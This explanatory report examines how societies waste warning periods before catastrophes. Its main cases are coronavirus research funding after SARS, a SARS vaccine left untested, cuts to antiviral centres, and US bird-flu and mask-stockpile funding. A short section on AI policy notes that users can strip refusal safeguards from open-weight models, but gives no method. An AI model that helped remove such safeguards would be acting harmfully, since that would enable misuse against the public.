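# Complacency and wasted warnings in preparing for catastrophe

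## What it means to waste a warning

Societies often learn of a danger well before it does serious damage, but often fail to build the defences they had time to build. Money and attention rise during an emergency and fall when it ends, so much the same gaps remain the next time. The best-documented examples come from infectious disease. The pattern also occurs with floods, computer failures and road safety, and some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now worry about the same pattern in their own field.

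A warning period is the time between someone receiving a credible warning of a harm and the harm arriving. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, had killed people by the late 1950s, but doctors did not recognise the disease until 1981, as the World Bank economist Olga Jonas recounted in *Pandemic Risk* (2013). That delay, partly due to weak public health systems, was not a warning period, because nobody knew there was anything to prepare for.

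The length of a warning period also depends on which warning one counts. For COVID-19, the period was about seventeen years if it began with SARS, a related coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed 800 of them. SARS was a warning shot, meaning a limited harm that shows a larger one is possible. The period was a few weeks if it began in mid-January 2020, when, according to Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, evidence of spread between people was mounting and many health authorities were still waiting for proof.

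Most warning periods occur without anyone arranging them. H5N1 bird flu spread to birds and poultry in more than 60 countries in 2005 and 2006, and health officials feared that a mutation would let it pass easily from person to person. When Jonas wrote seven years later, that had not happened. Bought time, by contrast, is the part of a warning period that exists because someone deliberately delayed the harm. A government that slows an outbreak with travel restrictions buys time, and so does a company that holds back a dangerous product.

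Nearly all the historical evidence concerns time that people had without doing anything to get it, and it may apply only in part to time gained by deliberately delaying a harm. People who delay a harm have given something up to do so, know what the delay is for and may have some idea when it will end. A health ministry watching a bird virus has none of these advantages. But delaying a harm can also hide it, and people find it hard to stay worried about something they cannot see.

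### Panic and neglect

This pattern is usually called the panic-neglect cycle: money and attention surge during a crisis, then are cut once it fades. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) credits the phrase to Peter Sands, who by then ran the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Sands had earlier chaired the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank set up after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. The group's report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, published on 25 May 2017, describes governments spending heavily on a serious outbreak and then failing to fund preparedness once it is out of the news. The Bank's press release, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), also mentions "panic and neglect" near the top.

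The phrase "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" seems to have been Jim Kim's. Sands credited it to Kim, then the World Bank's president, in the Bank's *Financing pandemic preparedness*, a blog post Sands wrote before the launch. Edwards (2017), in *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*, reports that Kim used the line on stage in Oxford on 4 April 2017. He was complaining about his own fund for outbreak emergencies. Fifteen donors had shown interest when he first raised the idea, but only Japan and Germany were left by the end. Kim was trying to raise money and had reason to exaggerate, but exaggeration would not easily explain a drop from fifteen donors to two.

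Others had described the same pattern earlier in different words. Jonas wrote in 2013 of "pandemic fatigue" in the media and "pandemic amnesia" in governments. A United Nations panel complained in *Protecting Humanity from Future Health Crises* (2016) that complacency and inaction had too often followed global panic. The same year, Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porreca proposed a "fear-apathy cycle", which the international relations blog Duck of Minerva revisited in *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020). Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all looking at the same few outbreaks.

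Two phases leave a good deal out. Richter and Zuercher (2021), in *The Epidemic Failure Cycle hypothesis*, kept panic and neglect and added a phase on either side of the panic. Their cycle runs as follows:

1. **Negligence**, between outbreaks. Ebola had broken out 28 more times between its discovery in 1976 and 2013, yet health agencies rarely dealt with the underlying causes.
2. **Arrogance or denial**, when the first cases appear. In early 2014 the president of Guinea indicated that Ebola was under control, and the World Health Organization (WHO) thought local services could manage, because earlier outbreaks had burned out. In early 2020 Germany's health minister asked for "attentive calmness".
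3. **Panic**, when the outbreak is plainly out of hand and governments turn to drastic measures such as lockdowns.
4. **Analysis and self-criticism**, when the inquiries report. One Swiss study concluded that Switzerland and many other European countries had lost much of February 2020 to inaction.

After that, negligence returns. Richter and Zuercher present the cycle as a hypothesis and an idealised sequence. Its good fit to two outbreaks does not test it, because they had already classed both outbreaks as failures. The fourth phase is still a useful addition, because if neglect follows even after inquiries produce long lists of remedies, ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

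It can be part of one, though. Richter and Zuercher suggest that one cause is too much trust in the last outbreak. Planners before 2020 prepared almost entirely for influenza. People without symptoms spread the new virus widely, which experts who reasoned from SARS had not expected. A government that had faithfully carried out its influenza plan would still have lacked some of what it needed, but not through neglect.

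### Four tests

Calling a warning "wasted" is easy after a disaster. To make it a finding, each case here has to face the same questions:

1. Did anyone know of a useful defence during the warning period?
2. Were the means to build it available?
3. Did anyone build it and keep it up?
4. Would it have reduced the harm?

Time counts as wasted only when people knew about the danger, had the means to prepare, did not prepare, and would have been protected if they had. If they lacked the knowledge or the means, or if the defence would not have worked, the problem is a different one.

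Malaria comes close to the full pattern. Brookings cites 75 resurgences of the disease in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, most of which happened because policymakers cut funding for control programmes that were working once malaria seemed beaten.

The second test raises the question of whose means count. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness put the cost of better preparedness at less than a dollar per person per year in countries with a reasonably sound health system, and at more where basic care is missing. Civil wars had hit parts of West Africa not many years before the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so those governments may not have had the means, but rich donors clearly did. For the world as a whole, the sums look affordable. Jonas estimated that decent human and veterinary health services in developing countries would cost $3.4 billion a year. She compared that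 with an expected pandemic loss of about $30 billion a year, based on a 1 percent annual chance of a pandemic costing $3 trillion. Brookings cites an estimate of about $500 billion for the expected loss. The gap between the two loss estimates shows how uncertain they are, but both are many times the cost of preparing.

The fourth test is the hardest because it depends on what would have happened if people had heeded the warning. The UN panel wrote that governments had not carried out most of the recommendations from a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and that doing so could have saved thousands of lives in West Africa. That may well be right, but panels tend to make such claims, and a case needs firmer evidence, such as a comparison with a place that did build the defence.

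Budgets can mislead on the third test, because spending may fall after a crisis for reasons other than neglect. A country needs to build a laboratory only once, for example. McKinsey's 2021 chart *Panic, neglect, panic, neglect* shows preparedness costs starting high for a couple of years, while countries close the gaps, and then settling at a lower steady level. Cuts can also make sense when more spending would buy little extra protection, or when the danger has shrunk. For the first few years, the spending curves of a well-run programme and an abandoned one can look alike. The sign of neglect is that spending doesn't hold at a steady level, so staff who leave are not replaced, stocks expire and surveillance stops.

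The Brookings figures show the difficulty. They cover donor money, in 2017 dollars, for "global functions", meaning health work that benefits many countries at once.

| Year | Donor money for global functions | Share of donor health funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.9 billion | 23% |
| 2015 | $7.3 billion | 29% |
| 2017 | $7.0 billion | 24% |

Brookings interprets this as panic over Ebola followed by neglect. But the total fell by only 4 percent after 2015 and stayed almost a fifth above its level before Ebola. The share dropped mainly because donors' overall health spending rose, from roughly $25 billion to $29 billion. The category also includes spending such as drug research for neglected diseases, so the total could mask a steeper fall in pandemic funding, which Brookings does say donors failed to sustain. The table is only suggestive evidence of a cycle.

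In *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*, Furst, Antonio and colleagues (2026) log 28,176 research awards worth at least $25.9 billion. They consider existing pandemic financing poorly suited to sustaining investment between emergencies. Their database begins in January 2020, so it can't be used to compare current funding with pre-pandemic levels. Sharma and colleagues use a model to estimate the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20 percent per decade. Lower spending would be easier to defend if the danger had fallen since COVID-19.

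The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember the warnings that disaster followed. Anyone who starts from famous disasters and searches backwards will nearly always find an ignored warning, because people are always issuing warnings. Such a search misses the warnings that people heeded and the ones they ignored without harm. A government that did nothing about H5N1 in 2006 had suffered no pandemic harm as a result by 2013. Even the malaria count has this weakness, since it lists only resurgences and omits any programmes that governments cut without a resurgence following.

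### Four ways to lose time

The simplest way to waste a warning is to let attention fade. A health minister has patients today and a pandemic at some unknown date, so preparedness becomes harder to justify each year that nothing happens. The journal editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025) describes governments withdrawing resources once the immediate threat subsides, and asks, five years after the first COVID-19 case, whether this time will be different. Sharma and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think the pandemic turned indifference into active resistance in many societies.

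Success can also look like a false alarm, which is a warning after which no harm occurs, or people believe none occurred. In one version of this, called the preparedness paradox, successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed. Sands wrote in his preface to the 2017 report that "the mark of success is that nothing happens". The Year 2000 computer problem is the standard example, though a disputed one. Luck can have the same effect. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than many ordinary flu seasons, and concern about pandemics, which was already falling, dropped further. Richter and Zuercher, drawing on Price-Smith and Porreca, suggest that this episode and the quick containment of SARS both made officials slower to act on Ebola in 2014.

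Protection also changes behaviour. In risk compensation, people take more risk because they feel better protected. For example, a driver might speed up after buckling a seat belt. The levee effect occurs when protection against small floods leads people to build on a flood plain, where a large flood will then do more damage. Crowding out happens when one protective measure reduces support or effort for another. All three effects are plausible, but for some of them the measured evidence is much weaker than their plausibility suggests.

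Finally, a country may lack the capacity to do the work. In 2016 WHO launched the Joint External Evaluation, a peer review of countries' defences against outbreaks. By the spring of 2017, 37 countries had completed it, but only Tanzania, Pakistan and Eritrea had worked out what their plans would cost. The others had not necessarily lost interest. Diagnosing a gap takes much less time than finding the money and trained staff to close it, so a warning period can run out even while everyone is working hard.

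### Safeguards, societal defences and open-weight models

In AI, safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop misuse of its own models. The developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that catch what the model fails to refuse, or limit access to vetted customers. All of these depend on the developer controlling who uses the model and how.

Societal defences are protections outside the AI model, such as patched software, vaccines, and checks on who is ordering which DNA. They work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes changing what AI systems can do from adapting society to them, and treats adaptation as a necessary complement. Sharma and colleagues, writing about pandemics, also list screening DNA orders and limiting language models as separate countermeasures.

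Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer cannot enforce safeguards, because users can strip out the refusals and there is no account to close. Safeguards on a leading model therefore hold back a particular kind of misuse only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the leading models and becoming widely available, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues for making the most of these buffers instead of trying to keep the capability contained. Part of any buffer exists whatever the leading developers do, because others need time to catch up. Safeguards add time mainly at the start, by keeping a capability out of general use while only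 the leading developers have it.

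## Coronavirus vaccine research after SARS

Before 2003, doctors knew coronaviruses mainly as a cause of colds, but SARS changed that within months. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a branch of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), raised its funding for coronavirus research from at most $5 million a year to $51 million, according to STAT News figures cited by Quartz. Many new researchers entered the field, and some who had spent their careers on the basic biology of coronaviruses began working on vaccines and drugs.

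SARS then disappeared. NIH coronavirus grants rose from 28 in 2002 to 103 in 2008 and then fell steeply, according to InSight+'s *For experts who study coronaviruses, a grim vindication*. "They rush in and they rush out," the virologist Susan Weiss said of her colleagues.

### Funding and publications up to 2019

*The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* (Head, Brown and colleagues, 2020) adds up research awards from public and charitable funders between 2000 and 2017. Coronaviruses received about $0.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of the money for infectious diseases. Funders awarded almost half of that in just two years: 2004, the year after SARS, and 2015, after outbreaks of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). MERS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, had killed 912 of the roughly 2,400 people known to have caught it by 2019.

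Publications followed a similar course. In *Coronavirus*, Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020) searched a large journal database for articles with these viruses or diseases in their titles.

| Measure | Peak after SARS | Peak after MERS |
|---|---|---|
| Research awards (Head and colleagues) | $149.5 million (2004) | $87.7 million (2015) |
| Journal articles (Klingelhöfer and colleagues) | 679 (2004) | 340 (2016) |
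| Coronavirus articles per 10,000 science articles (Klingelhöfer and colleagues) | 8.41 (2004) | 2.46 (2016) |

The award figures probably exaggerate the swings, because a grant awarded in 2004 could pay for several years of work. That may be why the number of NIH grants peaked four years later than the money did. But publication counts, which don't depend on award dates, fell too. Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, measured papers on each disease as a share of all papers in medicine and biology. The share for SARS dropped sharply after 2005, and the later peak for MERS was less than a sixteenth as high. Research on HIV held steady over the same two decades. The trends were the same within virology alone. Kagan and colleagues also relied on titles, so they missed papers about SARS that didn't name it in the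 title.

Coronavirus research fell only part of the way back to its pre-SARS level. Before 2003, the yearly number of coronavirus articles had never reached 100. In 2018, well after the MERS peak, it was 273. *Blind Spot*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, put NIH spending on coronavirus research at about $685 million from the 2003 financial year to early 2020, an average of roughly $38 million a year. That figure is generous because it includes every project with at least some coronavirus work, but the period is still hard to describe as one of complete neglect.

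Some of the fall was also reasonable. Nobody was catching SARS, while HIV was killing people every year. HIV received $42 billion of the money that Head and colleagues tracked. The NIH budget stayed roughly flat for much of the period, so more money for coronaviruses would have meant less for other research. Jairam Lingappa, an epidemiologist who had published several SARS studies, moved to HIV partly out of interest and partly because he saw SARS fading as a threat. He told Quartz that the American funding system "tends to focus on the thing that hurts now".

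This defence is weak because evidence of danger kept growing while funding shrank. A 2007 review called the combination of SARS-like viruses in Chinese horseshoe bats and the eating of exotic animals "a time bomb". In 2013 a team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology reported a bat virus that could enter human cells through the same surface receptor as the SARS virus. From 2016 another bat coronavirus killed about 25,000 piglets in Guangdong. Also in 2016, WHO put coronaviruses on its list of pandemic threats that needed urgent research. The researchers who recall these warnings in InSight+ mostly worked on coronaviruses and had wanted more funding for that work, but the WHO list was drawn up before the pandemic and did not depend on their opinion alone.

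About 95 percent of the money that Head and colleagues counted went to pre-clinical research, the work that comes before tests in people. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, companies were involved in only six active clinical trials of coronavirus vaccines or treatments, according to Public Citizen. All six were in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, and all had public support.

### The SARS vaccine from Houston

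Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi run a vaccine centre at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. They specialise in vaccines that drug companies see little profit in. With NIAID money, they developed a SARS vaccine that used a purified viral protein, much like existing hepatitis B vaccines. Hotez (2020) told a committee of Congress in *Beyond Coronaviruses* that the vaccine protected laboratory animals from SARS.

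The team was ready to begin human trials in 2016, about five years after starting work and thirteen years after the SARS outbreak. By then funders had turned to MERS, Ebola and Zika. Companies had no interest in a product that governments would stockpile and hope never to use. The team could not raise the money for a trial, and in March 2020 at least 20,000 doses were still in a freezer in a Houston strip mall (Holley, 2020, *Inside the Frantic—and Frustrating—Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine in Texas*). Hotez and Bottazzi wanted $3 million to start testing the vaccine against COVID-19.

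Their story became a popular example of a wasted warning. "We had the vaccine ready to go," Hotez told Congress, and The Independent reported that the vaccine might have prevented the outbreak. Hotez was more careful in his written testimony, where he wrote that with earlier investment "we potentially could have a vaccine ready". But he also suggested that a few million dollars could have saved $10 billion to $100 billion, a return of 10,000 to 100,000 to one. Those ratios fit an investment of $1 million, not a few million, and leave out the chance that the vaccine would have failed.

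The vaccine was "ready to go" only into its first tests in people, and it had a large chance of failing. As late as 2013, up to 94 percent of vaccines that entered development failed, and those that succeeded took an average of 10.7 years from pre-clinical work to approval, according to research cited in *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues, 2021). A trial in 2016 could have shown whether the vaccine was safe and produced antibodies, but not whether it prevented SARS, because the disease was no longer spreading.

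The vaccine was also for a different virus. Hotez pointed out that the two viruses were about 80 percent similar and used the same receptor. Early laboratory experiments also appeared to show that blood from people who had recovered from SARS could neutralise the new virus. These were good reasons to run a trial, but they were far from showing that the vaccine would protect anyone. The Omicron variant is a reason for caution, because it escaped a large share of existing antibodies even though it was a form of the same virus that the COVID-19 vaccines targeted. But those vaccines still protected people against severe disease, and Bottazzi had claimed only that hers would make COVID-19 less severe. Her vaccine might therefore have helped somewhat, but 20,000 doses would have been enough only for trials, not for an epidemic.

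Hotez and Bottazzi were seeking money when they made these claims, so they had a stake in them. Stanley Perlman, a coronavirus expert at the University of Iowa, was less critical of the funders. In Politico's *How the feds missed their chance at a coronavirus vaccine* (2020), he said that in retrospect SARS vaccines might have deserved to be pursued more vigorously, but that letting them lapse was "not an unreasonable decision" at the time. Some of the other SARS vaccines had caused dangerous side effects in animals. Hotez and Bottazzi had designed theirs to reduce that risk, but only a human trial could have shown whether it did.

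The Houston vaccine therefore meets three of the four conditions for wasted time. People knew of the danger and a possible defence, the money needed was trivial by the standards of medical research, and nobody provided it. The evidence for the fourth condition, that the vaccine would have reduced the harm in 2020, is weak. A safety trial still looks worth funding at $3 million, less than 1 percent of what G20 funders spent on coronaviruses, because it would have produced human data on a vaccine of this kind by January 2020.

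A vaccine against many coronaviruses would have avoided the problem of preparing for the wrong one. Three leading vaccine researchers proposed one to NIAID in 2017, but its reviewers gave the application a low priority score (United for Medical Research, *Vaccines that can protect against many coronaviruses could prevent another pandemic*). In November 2020, NIAID invited applications for emergency awards to do this work. In March 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, promised up to $200 million for vaccines against the family of coronaviruses that includes SARS and COVID-19 (Cohen, 2021).

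Not funding the proposal looks like a worse mistake than leaving the Houston vaccine in a freezer, because the proposal directly addressed the uncertainty. But a grant in 2017 would probably not have produced a finished vaccine by 2020. Since the pandemic began, funders have awarded roughly $470 million for broadly protective coronavirus vaccines, which are still in development.

### Why the COVID-19 vaccines came quickly anyway

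Manufacturers had effective COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. This speed suggests that funders had not entirely ignored the warning from SARS.

Kiszewski and colleagues looked for the explanation in older research on ten technologies that developers were using in COVID-19 vaccine candidates. They searched for published studies of each technology and traced the NIH grants that the studies acknowledged. The NIH spent $17.2 billion on this research between 2000 and 2019, about 35 times what Head and colleagues counted for coronavirus research of every kind over nearly the same period.

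Kiszewski and colleagues studied vaccine research on particular threats, including coronaviruses, Ebola and Zika, and found that each outbreak set off a surge of NIH-funded publications that soon faded. The drop for coronavirus vaccines after 2015 was especially steep. They suggest this was partly because researchers cannot test a vaccine's protection when nobody is catching the disease, and do not know which strain will come next. Work on general methods avoids both problems because researchers can test a method on any disease that is circulating.

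Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines show how this saved time. Many older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a purified piece of one, so manufacturers have to work out how to produce each new virus or protein. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make the protein. To target a new virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Moderna had already tested its mRNA vaccines against other germs in about 1,000 people, Politico reported in January 2020, so regulators had some safety data before the new vaccine existed. NIH (2020) expected early human tests to be possible within three months, compared with 20 months for an experimental SARS vaccine.

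Speed would have helped less if researchers had not known which protein to make. Coronaviruses use their spike protein to enter cells, and the spike changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it teaches the immune system to recognise the spike's earlier shape, but the protein on its own tends to flip into the later one. Researchers studying MERS had found small mutations that hold it in the earlier shape. Holley relates that Jason McLellan, a structural biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked on SARS and MERS for years, told an interviewer that his team "knew exactly what mutations to put into this". Within weeks the team had mapped the new coronavirus's spike in three dimensions, and by the spring an NIH scientist working with Moderna had a vaccine in an early trial.

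Coronavirus research therefore deserves credit alongside general research. It produced the spike work during the same years of modest funding that left the Houston vaccine without a trial. It also helped vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier, because researchers had taken two such MERS vaccines through phase 1 trials before MERS waned. Most of what helped in 2020 was knowledge that scientists could apply to a new virus.

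Kiszewski and colleagues did not show that the $17.2 billion caused the success. Decades of heavy NIH spending have produced no HIV vaccine, while the NIH contributed little to the published research behind the approved Ebola and dengue vaccines. Kiszewski and colleagues also counted only published work, which can appear up to three years after the funding, so they may have undercounted recent grants.

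Still, governments used part of the warning period after SARS well, even if SARS was not the main reason for most of the spending. The losses were probably greater for drugs than for vaccines. The world entered 2020 with no proven coronavirus treatment. Remdesivir, one of the first drugs that US regulators authorised for emergency use against COVID-19, was available partly because two coronavirus researchers, Ralph Baric and Mark Denison, had kept their funding when many others lost theirs. An effective drug would have been most useful in the first year, before anyone could get a vaccine.

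### The fall after COVID-19

The pandemic removed any doubt that coronaviruses could cause a catastrophe, so the years since are a better test of whether funders learned from the earlier fall in funding. For *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected records of coronavirus vaccine research grants from a public database, covering January 2020 to December 2025. They sorted the grants with a keyword program, checked the results by hand, and separated vaccines meant to give broad protection from those aimed at particular existing strains. They counted grants for MERS vaccines as broad because such vaccines could help against a future pandemic.

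Identified funding for coronavirus vaccine research totaled just over $6.7 billion, 51 percent of it awarded in 2020. Almost all of the 2020 money went to vaccines against the virus then circulating. Interest in broadly protective vaccines grew after new variants exposed the limits of the first vaccines, and funding for them peaked in 2022.

| Year | All coronavirus vaccine grants | Broadly protective vaccines |
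|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $500 million | $199 million |
| 2023 | about $500 million (7.4% of the six-year total) | $99 million |
| 2024 | about $115 million (1.7%) | $35 million |
| 2025 | $35 million | $26 million |

The United States accounts for much of the decline. It awarded nearly $2.5 billion between 2020 and 2023, about $51 million in 2024 and about $6 million in 2025. None of the 2025 money went to broadly protective vaccines.

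The fall in the total is weak evidence of neglect by itself, because developing the first COVID-19 vaccine was a one-time expense. The last column is better evidence because it covers funding for work on the next coronavirus, which fell 87 percent in three years. Funding for mpox vaccines also fell by about four fifths between 2023 and 2025, after a global outbreak that began in 2022.

The method makes the drop look sharper than it was. Fleming and colleagues assigned the whole value of each grant to the year it began, so a five-year award from 2022 counts fully in 2022 and not at all in 2025, even if the laboratory is still spending the money. With only two broad grants in 2025, one more large award would have made the drop noticeably smaller. They also had no figures for company spending, which could be large. On the other hand, the database leaves out the US government's cancellation of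 existing grants in 2025, which makes the drop look smaller. CEPI, which has an interest in more vaccine funding, paid for the study but played no part in the analysis.

Fleming and colleagues conclude that funding has returned to near pre-pandemic levels. Their data begin in 2020 and cannot show that, but a rough comparison supports it. The $35 million for 2025 is close, after adjusting for inflation, to the yearly average that Head and colleagues found for 2000 to 2017. Because that average covers all coronavirus research and the 2025 figure only vaccines, the field as a whole may still be better funded than it was before COVID-19.

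There were also some good reasons to spend less. Existing vaccines still protect people against severe disease from new variants, and they might give some protection against a new coronavirus. A stockpile big enough for a fast-spreading respiratory virus would be expensive to maintain. Above all, manufacturers have shown that they can design and produce an mRNA vaccine quickly once a new virus appears, so having a broad one in advance is less urgent. Fleming and colleagues accept these points but see value in developing a broad vaccine beforehand, ready for rapid manufacture. They also attribute the lower spending to less defensible causes, including opposition to vaccines and shifting political priorities.

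A government can reasonably rely on fast mRNA vaccine design instead of a stockpile, but only if someone maintains the technology. In 2025 the US health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, as The New York Times' *America Is Abandoning One of the Greatest Medical Breakthroughs* (2025) noted. A government that relies on fast design has less excuse for cutting the research that makes it possible.

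### The antiviral centres

The NIH had also tried to fill a gap in antiviral drugs, which can help while scientists are still developing a vaccine. There were no approved antivirals for four of the eight virus families that the NIH considered possible sources of the next pandemic. *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes how NIAID awarded about $577 million in May 2022 to set up nine centres for discovering antivirals for COVID-19 and for other viruses that could cause a pandemic.

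The money came from COVID-19 relief funds and was to last three years. The NIH expected to add two more years and $600 million, but in late 2024 it dropped that plan and offered the centres an extra year to spend what they had left. On 24 March 2025, Sumit Chanda, who led the centre at the Scripps Research Institute, received an email just before 1 p.m. ending his grant at 5 p.m. that day. He told Walsh (2025), in *A Conversation with Sumit Chanda, Antiviral Drug Discovery Scientist*, that the stated reason was, in effect, that the pandemic was over and the work was no longer necessary. The other centres lost their funding too. An NIH spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on the "chronic disease epidemic".

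The cut ended a $577 million programme, as Scientific American reported, but the government did not save the full amount. The centres were near the end of their three years and, by Chanda's estimate, had already spent about half a billion dollars. They mostly lost the time they needed to finish. Chanda laid off around 40 percent of his staff, many of whom had to leave the country because of their visas. His centre had a drug for Lassa fever, a sometimes fatal West African disease, that was safe and effective in mice. He believed a couple more years would have been enough to finish.

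Chanda has a stake in the programme, and many drugs that work in mice fail in people. Priorities can also change for good reasons, and chronic disease kills far more Americans than Lassa fever does. But in Chanda's account, the reason given for the cut was that the pandemic was over, even though the programme was meant for future pandemics. Companies are unlikely to take over the work, because they can't count on selling a pandemic drug until there is a pandemic.

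Another of the centres had just completed pre-clinical safety studies of a drug intended to work against coronaviruses in general. In September 2025 one of its partners, the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, chose the compound as a candidate for further development and appealed for donors to fund the work. The Houston vaccine had reached much the same point nine years earlier.

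## Bird flu money, mask stockpiles and health departments in the United States

Research findings can stay useful for decades without anyone paying to maintain them, but masks expire and trained staff leave, so much of a country's practical readiness lasts only as long as the funding does. The United States has prepared for H5N1 bird flu on and off for more than twenty years, with very uneven funding.

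H5N1 killed six people when it emerged in Asia in 1997. By November 2007 it had infected more than 330 people and killed over half of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). It rarely spread from one person to another, but a mutation could have changed that. In October 2004, production failed at a plant that supplied half of the United States' injectable flu vaccine. The resulting shortage showed how badly the country would cope if it suddenly needed vaccine for everyone.

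### The 2005 plan and its money

On 1 November 2005, President George W. Bush released a pandemic strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. He acknowledged there was no flu pandemic anywhere in the world, but said history gave "reason to be concerned" (CIDRAP, *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic*, 2005). About $6.2 billion would go to vaccines and antiviral drugs, and $251 million to detecting and containing outbreaks before they spread around the world (Office of Management and Budget, 2005). The largest part of the health department's share would expand vaccine factories in the United States.

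Congress voted $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion the following June, about 85 percent of the request. Health officials planned to spend the first instalment on drugs, vaccines, training and supplies such as face masks, with about $350 million going directly to the states, according to California Healthline's *Senators Question HHS Officials on Flu Preparedness Efforts*. The 2006 money included funds for 104 million N95 masks, which fit tightly and filter out airborne particles, and 52 million surgical masks (The Daily Wire, quoting Bloomberg News).

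This was a serious response to a warning, made before any pandemic had begun, but funding later fell far below its initial level.

| Fiscal year | Federal health money for pandemic flu |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |
| 2025 | $308 million |
| 2026 | $308 million |

The first four rows come from the Congressional Research Service and cover the whole Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The last two come from the *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that prepares for emergencies. They cover only ASPR's pandemic flu budget, so they leave out flu work at other agencies.

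The drop in 2007 looks worse than it was, because the 2006 figure included money that the White House had planned to spend in 2007. Even the lower level of recent years is about three and a half times the 2004 figure, adjusted for inflation, so the bird flu scare seems to have caused a lasting increase.

For 2008, the third year of the plan, Bush had asked for about $1.2 billion, and by November 2007 Congress had not provided it. Congress had also passed two bills that included pandemic money, one with $625 million and one with $764 million, but Bush vetoed both for reasons unrelated to pandemic flu. He vetoed the first over a timetable for leaving Iraq and the second over its total cost.

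### Factories, stockpiles and staff

Most of the flu money went through an account for one-time or short-term activities. That arrangement suits some purchases much better than others.

A vaccine factory can support itself once built, because people buy seasonal flu vaccine every year. From 2009, HHS helped pay for a factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina, that grows flu vaccine in cells instead of eggs. It still makes seasonal vaccine, and in 2024 its owner, CSL Seqirus, prepared about 4.8 million doses of an H5 vaccine for the government. A finished study costs even less to keep because it needs no upkeep.

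A stockpile goes unused between emergencies, but the government still has to store, guard and check the goods, and replace them when they expire. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined a separate pandemic stockpile that the department kept for its own needs. The department had 16 million surgical masks but little idea how many it needed. It also had 4,184 bottles of expired hand sanitiser, some more than four years out of date (Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Homeland Security’s pandemic stockpile a mess* (2014)).

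Buying new products also makes the old ones harder to maintain. One HHS agency develops new drugs and vaccines and makes the first purchase. The Strategic National Stockpile, the country's emergency store of medical supplies, then has to pay to store and replace them from its own budget. Each new product adds a permanent cost, so a flat budget covers a shrinking share of the total.

Trained staff are the hardest resource to keep because health departments can't stockpile them. When an epidemiologist leaves, the department loses years of local knowledge and contacts. Emergency money can pay for a replacement, but recruiting and training take months, and an outbreak may grow many times over in that time.

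A factory that makes only pandemic products needs government orders to stay open. ASPR's budget plan, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (July 2026), names sustaining commercial manufacturing in the United States and sustaining the stockpile as two of the agency's main problems.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

The 2009 pandemic came from a different virus, H1N1. As many as 89 million Americans caught it, and more than $6 billion was available for the response, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 12,500 Americans died, fewer than in many ordinary flu seasons.

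WHO soon faced accusations that it had overreacted. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of unjustified fear and a waste of public money. Critics also suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO's decision to declare a pandemic, but an independent review in 2011 found no evidence of this. WHO had to decide before anyone knew how severe the disease would be, so the mild outcome does not show that the decision was wrong.

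The pandemic was also the first real use of the United States' mask stockpile, and the government handed out about three quarters of the masks in it. A federally sponsored task force and the International Safety Equipment Association both recommended replacing the roughly 100 million masks the country had used, but the government did not, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. Unlike the association, which represents companies that sell masks, the task force had no obvious stake in the recommendation.

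Replacing the masks would have been difficult at first, because manufacturers had a backlog of two to three years on N95 orders. The backlog explains the delay until about 2012, but not after that. The Washington Examiner blamed the Obama administration in its headline, but the Trump administration did not replace the masks in its first three years either.

### The mask shortage of 2020

In March 2020 the stockpile sent out about 90 percent of its pandemic supplies. These included about 12 million N95 masks and 30 million other face masks, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). States had asked for far more, and hospitals ended up buying protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons.

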